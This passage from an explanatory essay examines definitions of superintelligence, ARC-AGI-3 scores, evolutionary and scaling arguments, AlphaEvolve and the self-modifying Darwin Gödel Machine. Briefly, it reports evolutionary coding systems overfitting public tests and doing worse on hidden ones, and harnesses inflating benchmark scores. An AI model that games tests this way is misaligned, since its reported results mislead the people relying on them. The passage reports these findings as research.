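| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Chess machine | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0635 |

The learner scores higher, although the chess machine would lead by 0.75 to 0.45 if the weights were equal. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple learner for the same reason: Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so a practical test could only approximate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. The score depends on the programming language used to measure length, and environments that need 100 bits or fewer determine nearly all of it, although almost all environments need more. An environment that needs 101 bits has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. A machine that learned to cure cancer might therefore score hardly any higher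 than one that had only mastered simple games.

A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the maximum score on this measure. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would have to calculate *K*. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would come on the scale. They suggest that we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specializes in processing what we see and hear. The formula can rank two agents, but we can't use it to tell when a machine has become superintelligent until somebody works out a score for human beings.

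Legg and Hutter openly ignore how an agent works. They would call Block's table machine intelligent if it scored well. They reply to Searle that if understanding improves an agent's performance, the score already reflects it, and if it doesn't, understanding has no practical importance.

### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers.

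Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's score also favours fast learners, since an agent loses reward while it is still learning. But unlike Chollet's definition, their score gives full marks to an agent whose designers built in the right moves.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The choice of definition can change whether a machine counts as superintelligent. A machine that learned very inefficiently but then surpassed us in every field would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by one based on learning efficiency, and we would face the same consequences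 either way.

### Is there one thing to exceed?

Chollet also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow independently of specific tasks. In his view, a mind is good at acquiring skills within some scope, and the human mind suits the problems people face. His example is that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, which they have rarely needed to do.

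The No Free Lunch theorem seems to support him. Roughly, under the theorem, no method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that in their measure the problems don't count equally. The world has regularities, and an agent that exploits them will do better in it than one that doesn't.

Bostrom's definition also doesn't require intelligence to be measured as a single quantity. A decathlon needs a points table when different athletes win different events, but not when one athlete wins all ten. Likewise, a machine far ahead of us in virtually every field would be superintelligent on any reasonable weighting of those fields. The definition counts only fields that interest humans, so the machine could be hopeless at problems no human cares about and still qualify.

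Chollet's objection is much stronger against claims that a machine is "ten times as intelligent" as a person, or that progress in one field will bring equal progress in the rest. It also explains why a machine that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others is so hard to judge overall.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch raises a different objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that a machine might think faster than we do but couldn't have a fundamentally better kind of mind, because people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on Turing's universal machine, which is limited only by time and memory, and thinks people are similarly universal because they can create new explanations without any fixed limit. If a machine had an explanation too long for us, we could use computers to make up for our lack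 of speed and memory.

Deutsch's argument may rule out a superintelligence whose ideas we could never understand, but it doesn't rule out one that outperforms us at everything. Speed alone could make a machine superintelligent in this sense. A research team competing with a machine that could do a century's thinking in ten hours would lose, even if the team could have followed the machine's reasoning had they lived long enough.

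People can do much less in practice than in principle. The man in Searle's room could in principle run a large language model by hand, but he would produce one token every 3,200 years. A reader can check each line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true. Deutsch could answer that we can look for a better explanation, and that ideas often get easier over time. Many teenagers now learn calculus, which only a few people in Europe understood in 1700. But some truths may have no explanation short enough to follow in a human lifetime.

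Deutsch would also reject Bostrom's comparison with animals. He thinks chimpanzees can't create explanations, so humans have crossed a threshold that a mind can cross only once. In his idea of quality superintelligence, Bostrom assumes there may be further thresholds of a similar kind. Turing proved that computation has a universal level, but nobody has proved the same for explanation, so whether there is a level above ours remains open.

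### AI in December 2026

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Its latest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. The games use no words or numbers, and each is unlike the others and existing video games.

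The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a capable person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%, and the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach".

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

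The setup had made an even larger difference to the original GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% with OpenAI's version. Constantin (2026) credits the harness for this score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Harnesses warrant suspicion because they can help only with certain puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

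But a harness can also supply something more general. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model keep its past reasoning and condense it when it got too long. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems fair to let a model do so too. If the adapted setup gives GPT-6.2 Astra only this sort of memory, 100% is the better estimate of what it can do, though 70.3% is better for comparing it with other models.

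A perfect score still doesn't show superintelligence. The foundation tried each game on ten people and kept it if at least two finished it, then based the standard for each level on a typical good performance. The total can't go above 100%, so the test can show that a machine matches capable people but not that it far exceeds them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also warns that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

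A perfect score also doesn't fully satisfy Chollet's own definition, because the test counts actions in the game and ignores computing and earlier training. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 each, while most of the games take a person a few minutes. Someone reading sixteen hours a day for eighty years would read about seven billion words. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on over a thousand times as much. The comparison is rough, because people inherit much from evolution and learn from more than reading, but today's models clearly need far more text than we do.

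No current system meets Good's definition, which requires beating people at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's allows a few exceptions, but current systems still fall short in too many areas to meet it. In parts of mathematics AI already meets his standard, having found proofs in 2026 that the best mathematicians had looked for and failed to find. It apparently doesn't meet it in AI research, since even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the boldest, said in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

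There is less evidence about open-ended work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and TecStudio reports that users of the model's successor have complained of failures. This evidence consists of a prediction and some anecdotes, and models have improved quickly at whatever researchers can score. Some of the fields on Bostrom's 1998 list are hard to score. General wisdom, for example, has no accepted test, so a machine could surpass us in it without anyone being able to prove it.

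## The argument that evolution has done it already

No machine is superintelligent yet, but natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec took this as a reason to expect thinking machines. He compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it, and people then outdid them within a few decades.

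David Chalmers put the argument into premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined it closely. Put together, their versions run roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by a blind, mechanical process.
2. This did not take extraordinary luck.
3. If a blind process can do this without extraordinary luck, people can do it too, either by running a similar process on computers or by finding another way.
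4. Therefore, people can produce human-level AI.
5. If they do, they will probably have a method that they can improve further.
6. Therefore, people can probably produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers thought this would happen within centuries unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevented it. Few scientists reject premise 1, though someone who thinks a non-physical soul controls our behaviour would. Most of the doubt is about whether evolution produced intelligence by luck and how many resources it would take to repeat the process.

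### The luck of having evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Brains may improve by small steps from the first nerve cells to human intelligence, so that most planets with life end up with something like us. Or human intelligence may require so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, like interviewing only lottery winners and finding that all of them bought a winning ticket, however bad the odds were.

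Philosophers disagree about how we should reason about our place among observers, and whether our existence is any evidence at all depends on the answer. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

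| | Before you learn your room number | After you learn it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

With SSA, learning that you are in a low-numbered room favours heads, because heads puts everyone in such a room and tails puts only 1% of people in one. With SIA, you start out favouring tails because it creates a hundred times as many people, and learning your room number then cancels this out.

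Under SSA, our existence is no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved intelligent beings find that it did. Under SIA, the hypothesis that it was easy gets a boost of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces that many times more observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, which makes some people suspicious of SIA. SIA also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave the idea any chance to begin with. However, it doesn't favour the easiest evolution possible, because we evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, and fewer observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere.

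### Octopuses, crows and locks

People who prefer SSA need evidence that the selection effect can't explain. That effect guaranteed that we would find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not that we would find it anywhere else.

Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once from a simple start, so they are unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus comes across a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, goes back to its lair and returns several times, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook,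 without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

The simple start may have been lucky. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the shared ancestor may have had an obscure feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lines, but all of them use proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never lead to human-level intelligence. No other species has reached our level, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

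Timing gives another clue. Imagine that many people each have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Among them, a lock that takes a million years on average will have taken about as long as one that takes ten hours, because anyone who was slow at either ran out of time. So we can't infer from the successful times how hard each lock was, but we can infer something about how many hard locks there were. If there were many, the people who succeeded would nearly always have finished just before the hour was up.

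Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years of an estimated 5.6 billion in which the Earth can support life. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, each with an average waiting time longer than the whole period, the share of successful planets that finish this early is roughly

$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^n.$$

That probability is about 20% for seven steps, 1% for twenty and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably few hard steps, and at most one of them probably came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But even a single step could have been hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Our late arrival also suggests that intelligence was not very easy to evolve, or we would probably have appeared sooner.

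This evidence supports premise 2 best for the period after nervous systems appeared. That helps the argument, because this period matters most to engineers, who already have working computers and don't need to reproduce the evolution of the cell.

### The cost of a rerun

To rerun the evolution of nervous systems on a computer, engineers would have to simulate a huge number of brains. Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore

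$$10^{25} \times 10^9 \times c,$$

where *c* is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000, the most detailed models about 10¹⁰, and models that treat many neurons as a unit perhaps between 1 and 10 per neuron.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The bottom of that range is about a thousand times lower than their own figures imply, and they don't explain why. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were getting ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would only just reach the lowest estimate.

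Over a year, the range is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The leading developers don't usually publish the size of their training runs, but the K2 Team's report describes a model with 375 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this run took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or less if the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Even if the largest run of 2026 was a thousand times bigger, it used about a ten-billionth of the operations in the lowest estimate for evolution.

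Engineers could take shortcuts, because evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, so selection often worked against it. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, set tests that get harder gradually, and score each candidate without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that they have no good way to tell which. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which would be enormous if the simulated world had to be realistic. They doubt that the shortcuts would reduce the computation enough.

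### Finding another way

Premise 3 doesn't depend on repeating evolution, just as people didn't have to repeat the evolution of birds to build aeroplanes. Moravec gives a reason to think that engineers can build anything evolution has made. If a device has 100 parts and each could be one of two kinds, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to try. But if a designer can perfect ten parts at a time, ten stages of about 1,000 combinations are enough. Evolution can't search 10³⁰ designs for a brain either, so it must have built brains in workable stages, from cells to organs to animals. Engineers can build in stages too, although they may not know the right stages.

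We also can't tell from the argument how long this will take. Moravec thought that computers were about a million times too slow, that the gap could close in ten years, and that machines might match people by the next decade. An unsigned reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), objected that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power. Both had a point, since today's systems needed vastly more computing power than Moravec had and also new ideas such as the transformer.

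Shulman and Bostrom note that this argument risks being circular. We need some reason to think that engineers are at least as good as evolution at producing intelligence, and that reason can't come from evolution's success. If we were already confident enough in engineers, we wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. By 2026 there is much better evidence of what engineers can do, in the systems they have built. These systems also use a shortcut that Shulman and Bostrom didn't list. They start from evolution's results, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

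### Past the human level

Premise 5 concerns what Chalmers calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible because, as he notes, getting better at it wouldn't make our babies geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. But learning algorithms and evolutionary search are extendible, because people can improve the procedure or run it for longer.

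One could reject this premise by arguing that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level. Neither seems likely. Our brains have to run on about as much power as a light bulb and fit through a birth canal, and a computer has no such limits. Machines already outperform the best people at chess and parts of mathematics. But being more intelligent than any human is a much lower standard than superintelligence. To get from the first to the second, Chalmers adds a premise about machines that design better machines, which nothing in evolution's record directly supports.

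### AlphaEvolve

Engineers now use evolutionary search on real problems, though not from a blank start. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs:

1. A user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus some other programs for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
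3. A language model writes a change to the parent's code.
4. The system runs the changed program and scores it, with easy tests first so that it can drop bad programs early.
5. It adds promising programs to the database and goes back to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs, not just the best ones, because a mediocre one may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best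 known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it found a way to make 593 equal spheres touch a central one; the previous record was 592.

AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. It also sped up an operation used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. The results were clearly worse when the researchers gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier attempts. They were also worse with only a small language model, so the evolution and the model both contribute.

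Others have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Zhong Junbo (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site IT168 that Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies evolution to the AI agent itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

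The process starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness with two simple tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. That agent reads its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Even weak agents stay in the archive and have some chance of producing offspring.

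Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also held with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search hadn't used. With that model, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

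Progress soon slowed when the agent that wrote the changes stayed the same. Results were also worse when the system always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

All this changed only the harness, while the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the procedure that writes the improvements editable. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by whole family lines, which makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants.

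### How much is evolution?

An evolutionary search can raise its score without inventing anything. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code the language models added were identical to lines deleted earlier from the same family of programs. The most common change was to adjust a number, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to help.

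The researchers then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used an ordinary tuning method to try 24 settings of the numbers in them. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. So late in a run, evolution mostly does work that a method needing less computing could do. On programming contests, two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems, even though their scores on the public tests had improved, because they had adapted to those tests rather than to the problem. The study didn't include AlphaEvolve, and a new record in mathematics counts however the search found it. But these results are a reason not to assume that every such success is natural selection on a small scale.

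The language model also makes AlphaEvolve's search far from blind. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in other ways, but good guesses evidently save much trial and error. Those guesses come from a model trained on human knowledge, so AlphaEvolve's success is not evidence that blind search could produce intelligence from scratch.

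### Who sets the test?

Someone also has to supply the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues say that problems that require manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Even in mathematics, writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

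Evolution needed no evaluator, because organisms that failed to reproduce disappeared. The physical world was already there to test them in, and it kept changing. When foxes got faster, rabbits faced a harder problem, and faster rabbits then made life harder for foxes. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's programming tasks stay the same however good its agents become. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents.

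In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues argued that superhuman AI will require open-ended search. As Zhang and colleagues summarize the definition, an open-ended system keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Television static doesn't qualify because nobody can learn anything from it, and neither does a times table, because it soon stops being new. Science has met both conditions for centuries. The case for open-endedness is that a system can't surpass human science by getting better at a fixed set of tasks, because it will eventually solve them all, and people chose them using what they already knew.

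This is convincing for tests that have a maximum score, but less so for a fixed rule that leaves unlimited room for discovery. The rules of a proof assistant never change, but there will always be new theorems to prove. AlphaEvolve, too, set new records with evaluators that people had written in advance. But a fixed rule can't pick out the theorems worth proving. For now people do that, and a machine that exceeded us in virtually every field would have to do it better than we do.

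### Comprehension evolved too

Human comprehension is also a product of evolution, so we could replace "intelligence" with "comprehension" in the premises. Premise 1 would be just as plausible, and Dennett accepted it. But Chalmers doesn't extend the argument this way. He measures intelligence in this argument entirely by behaviour, and he says the conclusion would matter even if the machines had no real understanding.

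He was right to be careful, because the comparison with flight works less well for comprehension. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Engineers may likewise find a way to produce intelligent behaviour that leaves out whatever makes people understand, as evolution did with termites. So the argument shows that a mechanical process can produce comprehension, but not that the one engineers choose will.

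Whether the argument carries over also depends on what comprehension is. If it means performing well on a wide range of tasks, the argument carries over unchanged, because engineers select for performance. If it requires an internal model or a grasp of reasons, the argument carries over only if the search also favours those. If it requires consciousness, we would need to know whether computers can be conscious, and Searle's objection to simulated brains would apply to simulated evolution too.

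Evolutionary search also has a practical problem, because nobody knows how to write an evaluator for comprehension. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, a formula a few lines long that compares the processor time and memory a job needs with what a machine has free. Engineers can read the formula and work out why it works well, but neither the formula nor the evaluator that selected it understands anything about data centres.

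## The argument from general learning methods and scale

Evolution's record suggests that some mechanical process can produce human-level intelligence, but it doesn't single out the process that AI developers use. Another argument starts from the record of learning algorithms themselves. It has three premises:

1. General learning methods get steadily better as people give them more computation and data.
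2. They have repeatedly overtaken systems into which experts built their own knowledge.
3. Nothing we know of would stop this improvement short of superhuman ability in nearly every field.

The conclusion is that if computation and data keep growing, learning algorithms will probably reach superintelligence. The first two premises describe the past, and there is good evidence for both. The third is about what we don't know, so naming a real obstacle would refute it. Most objections are attempts to name one.

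### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes their program.

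The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In the 1970s, DARPA, a US military research agency, held a speech recognition competition. Entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation. Researchers in computer vision used to program their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks have replaced those systems.

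Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price falls by a factor of ten every seven years or so, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years. A method that can use the extra computation improves without new ideas, while one that depends on its designers' knowledge improves only as fast as they can add to that knowledge.

Sutton's examples come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly. Some built-in knowledge has also survived. Sutton himself mentions that vision networks kept convolution, a design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image, since an object can appear in any part of it. So the history supports building in a little very general knowledge rather than none.

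General methods also took a long time to produce general systems. Search works for many games, but Deep Blue could only play chess. As Keller and Eisenmann recount, developers used to train a separate network for each task, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled for that task. Then language models, trained only to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, turned out to handle a vast range of tasks.

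In his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos had made the bolder conjecture that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. His evidence included an experiment in which scientists rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which then learned to see. This suggests that the brain uses much the same learning method for different senses. Domingos expected the master algorithm to combine five schools of machine learning, including neural networks, evolutionary search and logical rules. Neural networks have since achieved much more on their own than his prediction would suggest, although systems such as AlphaEvolve do combine several of the five.

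### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can state the first premise as a formula. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. *L* is the loss on new text, the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The second term shrinks as *N* grows, and the third shrinks as *D* grows. The first term, 1.69, never shrinks, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

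Hoffmann's team used this work to build Chinchilla, the model in Lampinen's experiment, and trained its 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as many tokens would take about a hundred times the computation.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the weights and text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
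| Total, with the fixed 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. At a loss of 1.81 this rises to about 16%, and even a perfect model would reach only about 18%. Using a hundred times the computation therefore removes about half of the avoidable loss. Because the returns diminish predictably, companies have been willing to pay for larger models before knowing what those models could do.

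A scaling law is only a curve fitted to past results. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the published data and estimated the fixed term at about 1.82. That is higher than the total loss the original formula predicts for the larger model, so at least one of the fits must be wrong about that model.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with intelligence. A model can lower it by learning spelling, stock phrases and the names of little-known footballers. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in an argument, and that a better model gives it a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, so an enormous improvement in reasoning barely shows on the loss curve. A visible drop in the loss, meanwhile, may come entirely from memorized details.

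For the same reason, a low loss isn't comprehension on any of the accounts described earlier. Vafa's transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable law of gravity. A low loss on new text is some evidence that a model has found real regularities, but it doesn't show which ones or whether the model knows why they hold.

A low loss doesn't amount to superintelligence either. The best possible prediction of what people write includes their mistakes, so a perfect predictor would continue a mediocre student's essay with mediocre work. But prediction can sometimes require more than human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2023 that the internet probably contains lists of large numbers followed by their two prime factors. Whoever made such a list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicted it would have to factor the numbers, which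 is vastly harder. Training on text therefore doesn't limit a model to the level of the people who wrote it, but it hardly ever rewards a model for exceeding that level.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose a different objective, reward. They hypothesize that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve to maximize reward in some environment. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects could collect more by learning about beaches and tides, then persuading people to help it, and eventually setting up a pebble-collecting company.

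TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the hypothesis as "so vague as to be almost meaningless". That criticism is fair to one half of the hypothesis, that an agent that gets the maximum reward must have every ability the environment requires for it, which is close to true by definition. The other half is a real conjecture that trial and error in a rich environment will in practice produce such an agent. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they grant that learning fails in some environments. An agent that begins by moving at random may pick up a few pebbles, but random movement won't lead it to do something as complex as founding a company.

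The best evidence for this argument is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward that came only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded it for either. But a computer can play millions of games of Go in a short time, and most real-world tasks can't be repeated that quickly.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to Silver and colleagues, objects to measuring success with a single number. It argues that intelligent beings pursue several conflicting aims, and that a machine with only one number to maximize could behave unsafely. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can combine several aims with weights. That may be enough to make a capable agent, but somebody has to choose the weights, and an error there could be dangerous.

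### Learning from experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They thought that imitating people had produced very broad systems but probably couldn't produce superhuman ones in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the data. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one to the other by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same.

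They therefore want rewards to come from results instead of experts' opinions. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. The agent can discover such a recipe if people eat the cake and report whether they liked it.

Mathematics was the natural place to start because a program can check the result. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof assistant. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a simpler experiment, in which it rewarded a pre-trained language model for correct final answers in a set format, without showing it any worked solutions. The model's success rate on problems from a difficult American school competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

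That summer, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the new proofs of 2026 followed. In 2021, Silver and colleagues had argued that systems trained on a fixed set of human data face an obstacle, because such data contain few solutions to unsolved problems. A large collection of films of squirrels gathering nuts, they wrote, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The results in mathematics matter a great deal for the third premise because they show that a model can start from human data and still go beyond it, at least where a program can check its work.

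Pre-training on text and reinforcement learning also make up for each other's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, so a model that started by producing random symbols would never learn to write a valid proof. Pre-training on text makes the model capable enough to succeed sometimes, and it can then learn by trial and error.

It is less clear how far this kind of training scales. In a large 2025 study, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as computation increases, and that the success rate at which the curve levels off depends on the method. More computation alone may therefore not be enough, although better methods and harder problems can start a new curve.

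### No free lunch

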